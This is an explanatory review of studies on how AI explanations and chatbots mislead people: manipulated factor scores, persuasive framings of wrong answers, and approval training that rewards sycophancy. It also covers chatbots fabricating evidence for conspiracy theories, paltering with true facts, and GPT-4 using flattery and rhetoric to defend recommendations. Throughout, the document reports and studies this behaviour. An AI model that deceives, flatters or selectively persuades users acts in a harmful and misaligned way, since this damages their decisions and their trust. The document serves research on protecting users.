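In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed that explanations edited by hand, for instance to hide sensitive factors, could mislead people into trusting an AI model. Li and Yin automated the editing in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024).

To collect examples of how people react, Li and Yin first had 272 participants each make 15 decisions with the help of an AI prediction and a list of factor scores. The scores came from LIME or SHAP, or from versions in which the researchers had randomly hidden or exaggerated some of them. They then trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the facts of the case, the AI's prediction and the factor scores. The network correctly predicted 65 to 79 per cent of the decisions it had not been trained on, depending on the task.

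They then ran the process in reverse, setting a target decision for each case and starting with random factor scores. A program repeatedly adjusted the scores to raise the network's predicted probability that a person would choose the target. It also penalised scores whose total contradicted the AI's prediction, because the mismatch might look suspicious.

Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns over 50,000 dollars, and the goal is to make people say that she earns less. The program might produce scores of +0.3 for her education, +0.3 for her occupation, +0.3 for her age and −0.8 for her working hours. The total of +0.1 supports the AI's prediction, but the most prominent score, −0.8, gives people a reason to doubt it. The program never queries the AI model, so the scores contain no information about how the model reached its prediction.

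To test a harmful aim, Li and Yin set targets that would make people's decisions unfair to one group. To test a helpful one, they set the target by combining people's unaided judgements with the AI's predictions, using a method that was generally more accurate than either alone. They compared the results with those of people who saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations:

| Task | Harmful target | Did decisions become less fair? | Did the helpful version improve accuracy? |
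|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over 50,000 dollars? | "Yes" for men, "no" for women | Yes, in wrong "yes" answers | Yes |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | "Yes" for Black defendants, "no" for white ones | Yes, in wrong "yes" answers | Yes |
| Is this text biased? | "Yes" for Democratic-leaning texts, "no" for Republican-leaning ones | Yes, in wrong "no" answers | Yes |
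| Is this text toxic? | "Yes" if it targets white people, "no" if it targets Black people | Borderline, in wrong "yes" answers | No |

Li and Yin measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' error rates. For example, if people wrongly said "yes" for 30 per cent of the lower-earning men and 15 per cent of the lower-earning women, the difference would be 15 percentage points. They measured two kinds of error in each of four tasks, and report that the harmful explanations had a clear effect in three of the eight comparisons.

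The helpful explanations made no difference to judgements of toxicity, perhaps because people already got more than 80 per cent of them right. The evidence for the helpful version is also slightly weaker, because Li and Yin recruited its readers in a later round instead of assigning everyone to an explanation at the same time.

On Klenk's indifference view, the helpful explanations were manipulative too. Li and Yin chose the scores for their effect on decisions, and the scores contained no information about the AI's reasons. A reader who made a better decision because of them still misunderstood why the AI made its prediction.

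Participants do not seem to have noticed anything odd. At the end, they rated the explanations for usefulness, transparency, clarity, satisfaction and fit with their own thinking, and said how much they would trust the AI. The ratings were mostly similar for harmful, helpful and ordinary explanations. The main exception was toxicity, where people who saw the harmful explanations trusted the AI less than people who saw LIME's.

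However, the survey had no question about whether anything looked wrong, and each participant saw only one type of explanation, so they could not compare types. In the income task, the total of the scores correlated with the AI's prediction at 0.57 for the harmful explanations, 0.41 for LIME and 0.88 for SHAP. Someone who tried to detect manipulation by checking whether the scores matched the prediction might well have suspected LIME first.

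The main strength of Li and Yin's study is that it measured actual decisions. The tendency the scores exploited can only be inferred, because the network learned that certain scores go with certain decisions, but not whether people were following the largest number, looking for support for a stereotype or doing something else. It also received no information about the individual reader, so it predicted how a typical person would react. Yang and colleagues did fit explanations to each participant's criteria, and an attacker could in principle combine the two methods.

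### Changing the framing of a wrong answer

A language model can support the same answer with a proof, a statistic or a sympathetic word, whereas factor scores leave little room for style. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how much such choices help keep people trusting a wrong answer. They imagine an attacker who cannot change the AI's answer but can alter the accompanying text, for example by tampering with the software that displays it.

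The study used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models, on subjects from medicine to law. A language model wrote an explanation for each answer, and the researchers varied four features:

- The reasoning could be a plain statement or one of six other kinds, such as an analogy, a step-by-step argument or a counterfactual.
- The evidence could be citations and statistics, an equation or proof (for maths and logic only), or a general appeal to what the model had learned.
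- The tone could be neutral, sympathetic or sycophantic.
- The format could be plain text or text with visual emphasis, such as bullet points and tables.

Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with the AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said whether they based their rating mainly on the explanation, their own knowledge or their general trust in AI.

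Fan and colleagues summarise the results with a "trust miscalibration gap". For a question *q* and a framing *s*, it is

Δ*T*(*q*, *s*) = average trust in the wrong answer with framing *s* − average trust in the right answer with an ordinary explanation.

If people rate their trust in the wrong answer at 4.5 and in the right one at 5, the gap is −0.5. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answer more. People who could always tell right answers from wrong ones would produce a large negative gap.

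The answer changes along with the explanation, so the gap does not isolate the effect of framing. A gap of −0.5 could mean that the framing had no effect and people half-recognised the error, or that the framing prevented much of the loss of trust that a plainly explained error would have caused. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare a framed wrong answer with the same wrong answer explained plainly.

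Across all the ratings, trust averaged about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, so people could tell them apart, but not well. Fan and colleagues emphasise a smaller difference, 4.53 for wrong answers against 4.59 for right ones, which comes from the roughly 65 per cent of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation. The difference is small partly because of how those ratings were selected. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably say that she had relied on her own knowledge, so her low rating would be excluded. Among ratings based on prior knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

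The gap varied much more between kinds of question than the average suggests:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
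| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 | −1.10 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

People could recognise errors on easy questions, but on hard ones they had little to go on except the explanation. The positive gap for business matters for the bank's client, whose question about the fund is more like a hard business question than an easy historical one. But a positive gap is odd, since ignorance alone should produce a gap of zero. The researchers removed the explanations that another language model rated as seeming least trustworthy, which may have left wrong answers with unusually persuasive explanations. Some of the right answers may also have sounded less plausible than the wrong ones.

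The gap also varied with age and education. It was −0.13 among people aged 18 to 24, which was not statistically significant, and between −0.45 and −0.58 in the groups from 25 to 64. It was −1.02 among those aged 65 or older, but that group had only five people. By education, the gap was −0.26 for people with only a high school qualification and −0.19 for those with some college education, compared with −0.53 to −0.57 for people with degrees.

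These two patterns may partly reflect the same group of people. The researchers recruited some participants at a university, and 84 of the 205 were under 25, so many of those with "some college" were probably students. The tests for these comparisons also treat each rating as independent, even though every participant gave about 40, so the differences look more certain than they are.

Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually led to more trust than a sympathetic or sycophantic one. Fan and colleagues conclude that a misleading explanation works best when it resembles an expert's. The highest-ranked combination, with a gap of +0.91, was step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis.

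The ranking of whole combinations is less certain. There were about 5,800 ratings of wrong answers and 126 possible combinations, an average of about 46 ratings each. Equations and proofs appeared only in maths and logic, which had 826 of these ratings, so combinations that used them probably had far fewer than average. Those combinations made up all ten of the lowest-ranked and five of the ten highest-ranked, as would be expected if small samples produced many of the extremes.

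Fan and colleagues measured people's self-reported trust, not whether they changed their decisions. Participants did not answer the questions themselves, before or after reading, and lost nothing if they trusted a wrong answer. A rating of 4.5 is also close to the middle of the scale, so many people may have been expressing doubt. Danry and colleagues came closer to measuring a change of mind with their before-and-after ratings of headlines. The idea that people trust citations because they defer to authority is also an inference. Citations are often a good sign in ordinary life, and participants may have reasonably assumed that the cited work existed.

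### Training on users' approval

An explanation can become fitted to its readers even if nobody sets a target decision or wants them to believe a wrong answer. Developers commonly refine a language model by asking people which of two replies they prefer. They train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly on the second model's predictions. As in Li and Yin's procedure, one program learns how people react and another adjusts the text accordingly, but developers aim for general approval, while Li and Yin aimed for a particular decision.

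Suppose half of the adviser's rationales mention a fund's past losses, and clients approve of 60 per cent of these and 70 per cent of the rest. In a simplified form of training, each round makes a type of rationale more or less common in proportion to its approval, so the ratio of rationales without losses to rationales with them is multiplied by 7/6. After ten rounds, the ratio has risen from 1 to (7/6)¹⁰ ≈ 4.7, and 82 per cent of rationales leave out the losses. After 20 rounds, 96 per cent do, even though the approval rates differ by only ten percentage points.

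Training could also fit explanations to different readers. Suppose hopeful clients prefer to read about growth, anxious clients prefer to read about safety, and their questions reveal which they are. A language model can then earn more approval by answering the two groups differently. Goethals and colleagues imagined a platform that deliberately gives each group the explanations it prefers. Approval training could produce the same pattern without the platform choosing it.

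A case from 2025 suggests that this can happen in practice. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had probably weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

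The chatbot experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues support part of the argument, because training an AI system on reactions like their participants' would reward agreement. But neither study compared the same model before and after training on user approval, so they can't establish that this training causes leading models to agree too readily. Schwardmann's results also give reason to doubt that users always reward sycophancy.

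Fan and colleagues found that participants trusted sycophantic wording less than neutral wording, so training on people's ratings may not produce flattery. It could instead produce sober text full of citations, which readers would find harder to recognise as an attempt to please them. However, the participants had not stated an opinion before they saw the AI's answer, so the sycophantic explanations could compliment them but not agree with them. People may dislike compliments from a chatbot but still enjoy its agreement.

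The same study suggests a danger unrelated to flattery. Its participants trusted wrong answers about business half a point more than right ones. If a developer used ratings like these to train a financial adviser, the training would favour persuasive wrong answers over less persuasive right ones. It is unknown whether this has happened in any deployed adviser, and trust ratings in an experiment may differ from the approval people give in ordinary use.

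Responsibility becomes harder to assign once a company knows about the problem. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, argues that deceptive explanations can result from technical limits, users' biases and a company's priorities, as well as from malice. She describes a grey area between accident and intent, in which people knowingly ignore a method's limits or take advantage of them. A bank that did not know its adviser had stopped mentioning losses would have made a mistake. If it found out, saw that sales had risen and left the training unchanged, it would be in that grey area.

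## Do these explanations work through bias or through misleading evidence?

A client who buys the wrong fund after reading the bank's rationale may have reasoned badly, or she may have reasoned well from what the bank told her. On the bias account, explanations mislead readers because they reason badly, for instance by giving a fact more weight because it suits them. On the evidence account, readers treat an explanation much as they should treat information from a source they have reason to trust, and go wrong because the information is false or one-sided.

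Bias and misleading evidence can both influence the same reader, but the two accounts predict different results. If bias is the main cause, an explanation's success should depend heavily on what its reader believes and hopes. If misleading evidence is the main cause, success should depend mainly on how much apparent evidence the explanation contains. In that case, the explanation should also be about as persuasive whether it supports or contradicts what the reader believes or hopes, and it should lose its effect once the reader learns that the evidence was bad.

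### Three true facts out of ten

Suppose ten facts bear on whether the technology fund will keep pace with house prices. Five count in favour, such as its low fees, and five count against, such as its two past losses. Each favourable fact doubles the odds, each unfavourable one halves them, and no two facts overlap. A client who starts at even odds and learns all ten stays at 50 per cent, because the doublings and halvings cancel out.

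The adviser shows her three favourable facts. If she treats them as a fair sample, her odds that the fund will keep pace rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. But a bank that wants to sell the fund would have found three favourable facts either way. A client who knows this learns nothing from them and stays at 50 per cent.

Most readers are somewhere in between, because they suspect that a source might be selecting its facts but don't know. A fact that doubles the odds is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true, say with a chance of 2/3 against 1/3. An adviser who picks facts fairly would then produce three favourable ones with a chance of 8/27 if the claim is true and 1/27 if it is false. An adviser who selects would produce them every time. If the client thinks one adviser in ten selects, she compares 0.9 × 8/27 + 0.1 = 0.367 with 0.9 × 1/27 + 0.1 = 0.133, which gives odds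 of 2.75 to 1:

| Chance she gives to selection before reading | Odds after three favourable facts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1% | 6.5 to 1 | 87% |
| 10% | 2.75 to 1 | 73% |
| 50% | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The client in the top row shows selection neglect. Whether that is a bias depends on what she had reason to believe about the adviser. If only one adviser in a hundred selects facts this way, 87 per cent is the right answer for someone in her position, even though this adviser has misled her. People learn most of what they know from others and can't investigate every source. But if she knows that the bank earns a commission on the fund, she has no good reason to put the chance of selection near zero.

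Telling her how the adviser chose its facts would help distinguish the two cases. If she goes back to 50 per cent, her reasoning was sound and only her assumption was wrong. If she stays near 89 per cent, her trust in the adviser no longer justifies her estimate. Participants in Leung and Urminsky's search experiments also had less of an excuse, because their own search terms caused the slant.

Suspicion offers only limited protection. A client who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the facts were selected still ends up 73 per cent confident, although all ten facts together support only 50 per cent. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) found that the ideal reasoner in their model could be misled even when the chatbot never invented a false claim, or when the reasoner knew that it might be sycophantic.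 Neither this finding nor Batista and Griffiths's proof shows that real readers reason so well.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If people respond to apparent evidence whether or not it is true, a chatbot should be able to argue them into a false belief about as easily as out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. An automated check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

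Except in the third experiment, the chatbots had permission to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief and how many of the claims made in support of the theories were false:

| Chatbot | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
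| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two rows, the rise and the fall in belief are statistically indistinguishable in size. However, large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

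Participants did not penalise the chatbot for misleading them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation in favour of the theory and by 0.37 after one against it. Participants also rated the arguments in favour as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more from them. The differences in argument strength and new information recurred in the second experiment, while the difference in trust was borderline. Costello and colleagues also report that, when all four experiments were pooled, participants gave better ratings to the chatbots that argued against the theories. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, so it is unclear which chatbots were rated better overall.

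The effect of corrections fits the evidence account well. After a chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. People who had been protecting a belief they liked would probably have given it up less readily. But the correction came immediately and was itself a persuasive chatbot conversation, which may be why belief fell below its starting point.

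Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. In 14.8 per cent of those conversations, the chatbot did not argue for the theory at all, and when the researchers read 60 of these, they found that it often ended up arguing against the theory. In the other conversations, it still had 64 per cent of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. The chatbot could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context, as the bank's adviser does with its three favourable facts.

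False claims also don't seem to be the main reason the models were persuasive in the fourth experiment. Of the three models that cooperated, Claude raised belief the most and had the smallest share of false claims. This is only weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways.

People who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in both directions, as they should if they considered it a reliable source. Political identification made no reliable difference. But the researchers had excluded committed believers and committed sceptics, so the experiments could not show whether these groups would respond differently from each other.

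The changes in belief only partly carried over to what people said they would do. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments in favour raised it by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model. People may be more careful about a claim when they have to repeat it under their own name.

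Readers also give some weight to good evidence when a wrong explanation accompanies it. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, showed people false claims that an AI system had mistakenly called true. People judged 59.6 per cent of the claims correctly without help, 42.0 per cent with the AI's explanation, 81.2 per cent with a professional fact-check, and 68.0 per cent with both. The last result is roughly what one would expect if people gave some credit to each of two conflicting sources, although each group had only 25 people.

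### Many claims and little personalisation

If explanations worked mainly by exploiting each reader's beliefs and weaknesses, an AI that knew its reader should be much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Some models received the person's opinion and their reasons for it. The researchers also used personal details such as age and party to train models or to choose between possible replies.

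Personalisation moved opinions by 0.43 percentage points more on average, and by less than one point more with every method. Instructing the AI to present facts and evidence moved opinions by 2.29 points more than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the basic instruction.

The researchers also counted claims that a fact-checker could verify and found that, across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The most persuasive settings were often less accurate. For example, 62 per cent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. However, the false claims themselves do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling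 one model to fabricate information did not increase its persuasiveness, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points.

These results are evidence against the idea that AI persuasion depends on a detailed profile of each person. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it works through bias, because a model can learn a lot about someone during the conversation and some biases are common enough to exploit without a profile. However, Yang and colleagues got people to agree with an AI more often by matching its explanations to each person's own criteria, so personalisation may matter more for explanations of a prediction than for political arguments.

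Asking a chatbot to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive, either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction in an experiment with 12,988 people and found no overall benefit. With GPT-4.1, the plain instruction raised the share of people who took the chatbot's side by 17.1 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for the instruction to use information. However, the experiment compared instructions, and a model told to use information may not use it well.

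Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went on to compare AI with skilled people. The main experiments again concerned British political issues. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of them later had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them:

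| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited its messages to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

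Readers were poor at noticing which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated with readers' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). On the evidence account, false explanations work because people can't check dozens of claims during a conversation, so they partly believe them.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported effect of coaching implies that debaters went from about three checkable claims per conversation to between four and five, so they matched the slowed-down AI with less than half as many claims.

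The link between the number of claims and persuasion also fits both accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little evidence, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular reader, or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Someone who relies on the length of the list could be misled by ten versions of one fact, which should count only once. The experiments did not distinguish between these three possibilities.

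People don't give every claim full weight. In the first conspiracy experiment, a conversation contained about 13 substantive claims. If each had doubled the odds, like the facts about the fund, readers would have become almost certain. But belief rose from about 54 to 68, as if each claim had raised the odds by roughly 5 per cent. Readers may have considered the claims weak or repetitive, allowed for the claims having been selected, or revised their beliefs too little.

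Information can also change behaviour, at least briefly. In the last of the 2026 experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI instructed to explain what donations achieve raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months.

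### Equal evidence with unequal effects

Defenders of the bias account can accept all this and still argue that equally strong evidence affects readers differently depending on what they believe or want. To test this, researchers could give the same explanation to people who know the same things about its source but differ in their beliefs or hopes. Comparing people with different hopes is the better test, because a prior belief, unlike a hope, can justify doubting an explanation that contradicts it.

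Mobius and colleagues, who found that students overweighted good news about their IQ, come closest to meeting this standard because they controlled how reliable the feedback was. Ditto and colleagues' pooled experiments also used matched evidence, but their participants differed in their prior beliefs. Neither study involved AI explanations.

Among the studies that did, the best support is Bauer and colleagues' finding that people adjusted their mental models in favour of what they already believed. This too is a difference in beliefs, not hopes. Gong and colleagues looked for a similar pattern with conflicting explanations and found no significant effect. Chan randomly varied people's goals, but measured whether they looked at an explanation, not how they weighed it. His results suggest how the two accounts could combine. People's wishes may determine what they read, and they may then reason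 normally from a one-sided set of facts.

The political experiments show that unwelcome evidence can be persuasive. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive AI they could design had an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

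The effect was larger on opponents of the policy than on supporters, whereas a strong tendency to reject unwelcome evidence should have produced the opposite pattern. But this does not show that people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence alike, because someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move up by only ten points.

Poor reasoning can also mean being swayed equally by strong and weak evidence. Danry and colleagues found that invalid explanations made people doubt true headlines about as much as valid ones did. These readers failed to weigh the evidence properly, but that failure doesn't depend on their prior beliefs or wishes. The finding supports a broader bias account than one limited to Carli and colleagues' two tendencies.

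Misleading evidence explains more of the average effect in these experiments than bias does. Chatbots moved people in both directions, were usually more persuasive when they made more claims, and lost their influence when someone rebutted the false claims. Bias is better supported as a reason why the same explanation affects some readers more than others. None of these experiments gave everyone the same AI explanation while randomly varying what they hoped to hear, so the size of that difference is still unknown.

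### What this means for the accounts of manipulation

Accounts that define manipulation by a weakness in the victim have a problem if readers can reason well and still go badly wrong. Susser and colleagues could say that the client is vulnerable because she depends on a source she can't check. But everyone depends on such sources, which strengthens Klenk's complaint that the idea of vulnerability is too broad. For the Cardiff philosophers, manipulation must bypass rational decision-making. A client who arrives at 87 per cent has reasoned from the facts she was given, so on their account the adviser's choice of facts is manipulation only if depriving someone of relevant facts bypasses their reason.

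On Noggle's view, whether the bank is manipulating the client depends on what counts as a mistaken belief. Her confidence is too high given all ten facts, but right given the three she has seen and her reasonable trust in the adviser. If her belief should be judged against the full evidence, a bank that deliberately hides the other seven facts is manipulating her. If it should be judged against the evidence she has, she has violated no norm and the bank has not tried to make her violate one.

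*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines manipulative output as persuasion that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage someone's decision-making. Invented evidence can meet this definition whether or not the reader is biased. An explanation that contains only true facts is harder to classify, because the paper defines rational persuasion as providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

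El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion can do harm when people lack important information, as when someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. The example does not mention anyone hiding the allergy, whereas the bank left out the losses to sell a fund. Their definition would have to count selective presentation of facts as misrepresentation to cover the bank's explanation.

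Carli and colleagues' definition has the same gap. If "biased" covers selecting facts, an explanation can be manipulative without relying on either of the tendencies they list, though those tendencies may make it more effective on some readers. Klenk's indifference view covers this case without any change. On that view, the bank manipulates the client if it chose the three facts because they sell the fund, even if she reasons perfectly.

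## What protects users?

A remedy can change the user, the task, the explanation or the law. Better reasoning alone isn't enough, because a client who reasons well will still be far too confident if her adviser shows her only three favourable facts out of ten. She also needs the missing facts, or at least a reason to suspect that some are missing.

### Warnings and experience

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants a similar warning and told them to think critically. The participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for answers the researchers had chosen.

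The third experiment had 420 students. The fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer to it. On the four earlier questions, the AI had been right every time for some students and wrong every time for others. Some students learned the correct answer after each question, while others got no feedback. Some saw only a one-line answer from the AI instead of talking to it. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer to the fifth question:

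| What the AI had done before | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, wrong four times | 21% | 48% |
| One-line answer, right four times | 25% | 19% |
| One-line answer, wrong four times | 6% | 16% |

Students who got no feedback were no less willing to follow a chatbot after it had given four wrong answers in a row. The unreliable chatbot persuaded them more often than the reliable one, by ten points. That difference could easily be chance, but an earlier experiment without feedback also found that a chatbot's record made no difference. Students who got feedback did learn whether to trust the chatbot, but this made a reliable chatbot more likely to mislead them when it was finally wrong. Two-thirds of the students who had seen it get four questions right gave up an answer they had been sure of when it argued against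 them.

The client will get little feedback of this kind. She may have to wait six years to find out whether the fund kept pace with house prices, and even then a good recommendation can turn out badly by chance. In an unplanned analysis, Spillner and colleagues found that people with experience of AI were better at resisting wrong written explanations. But someone can use an adviser for years without finding out when it was wrong.

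Knowing something about the subject helps more directly. Students had answered the first four questions confidently. In conversations without feedback, the chatbot won 81 per cent of disagreements about these questions when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. In the second experiment, students were unsure about the last question, and the chatbot was no more likely to win disagreements about it when it was right. Knowledge therefore protects people least on subjects where they most need advice. Professional expertise does not guarantee protection either, since experts in Lane and colleagues' innovation contest responded to AI rationales much as non-experts did.

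BCG Henderson Institute reports a similar result from an experiment on solving business problems with GPT-4. On a task beyond the model's abilities, people who used it did 23 per cent worse than people who didn't, and even users warned about wrong answers did not challenge its output.

Practice with a helpful AI may not teach people to manage without one. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines and their images were real. A chatbot with web search discussed the items with them and tried to correct their mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 21 per cent on average while they had its help. They also judged new items without help straight after these conversations, and their accuracy on those was 15.3 per cent lower in the fourth week than at the start.

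The study is better evidence that people gained no lasting skill than that they lost one. Their unaided accuracy, measured before each session's conversations, did not change significantly. Each unaided test also used only four new items, so one extra mistake lowered a participant's score by 25 percentage points, and people may have lost interest over the month. The researchers had removed every item that the AI misclassified in advance, so participants had little reason to practise doubting it.

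### Arguing with the chatbot

A sceptical user can ask the AI to justify its answers. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, examined what happens when users do this. Its researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment.

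When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and analysis to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mixture of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. It could tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and still recommend the same brand. This differs from the simplest form of sycophancy, in which a chatbot adopts the user's answer.

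*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants in the study at 244; the 72 may be those who tried to check the output. Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation was not necessarily a fault. The logs show which tactics followed a challenge, but not how many consultants would have resisted a plainer reply. Arguing with a chatbot does not seem to wear people down in general. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, longer conversations were associated with slightly less persuasion, and in their third, length made no difference.

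Still, a chatbot's defence of its own answer is a poor test of that answer. Walsh passes on the advice to check facts outside the chat, ask for neutral, academic replies and have another AI system look for counterarguments. Checking facts elsewhere is the most dependable, because it can turn up facts the chatbot left out. If the client looks up the fund's price history, she will see its two large losses, however well the adviser argues. A second AI system could also help, unless it relies on the same incomplete information.

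### Considering the opposite

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with new instructions. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced biased assimilation much more than being asked to be unbiased. The researchers found the same in a second experiment, in which students chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality.

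The earlier calculation about the client's contrary report shows why this instruction can work. She risked counting her prior twice, first against the report's quality and then against its conclusion. If she asks how good the report would look had it agreed with her, she will put its chance of being sound at 50 per cent, the rate for all such reports whatever their conclusion. Her prior then counts only once, and her confidence falls from 90 to 75 per cent, as it should.

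This technique counters confirmation bias, but it does little about goal over-valuation. The client could judge every report fairly, accept that she has a 30 per cent chance of losing a third of her deposit, and still give the flat too much weight while she is excited about it. She would need a different exercise, such as imagining that the loss has happened and asking whether she would still defend her choice. Neither exercise supplies facts the adviser has withheld, although trying to think of reasons against the fund may prompt her to look for them.

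### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing measures, which are meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide for themselves before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

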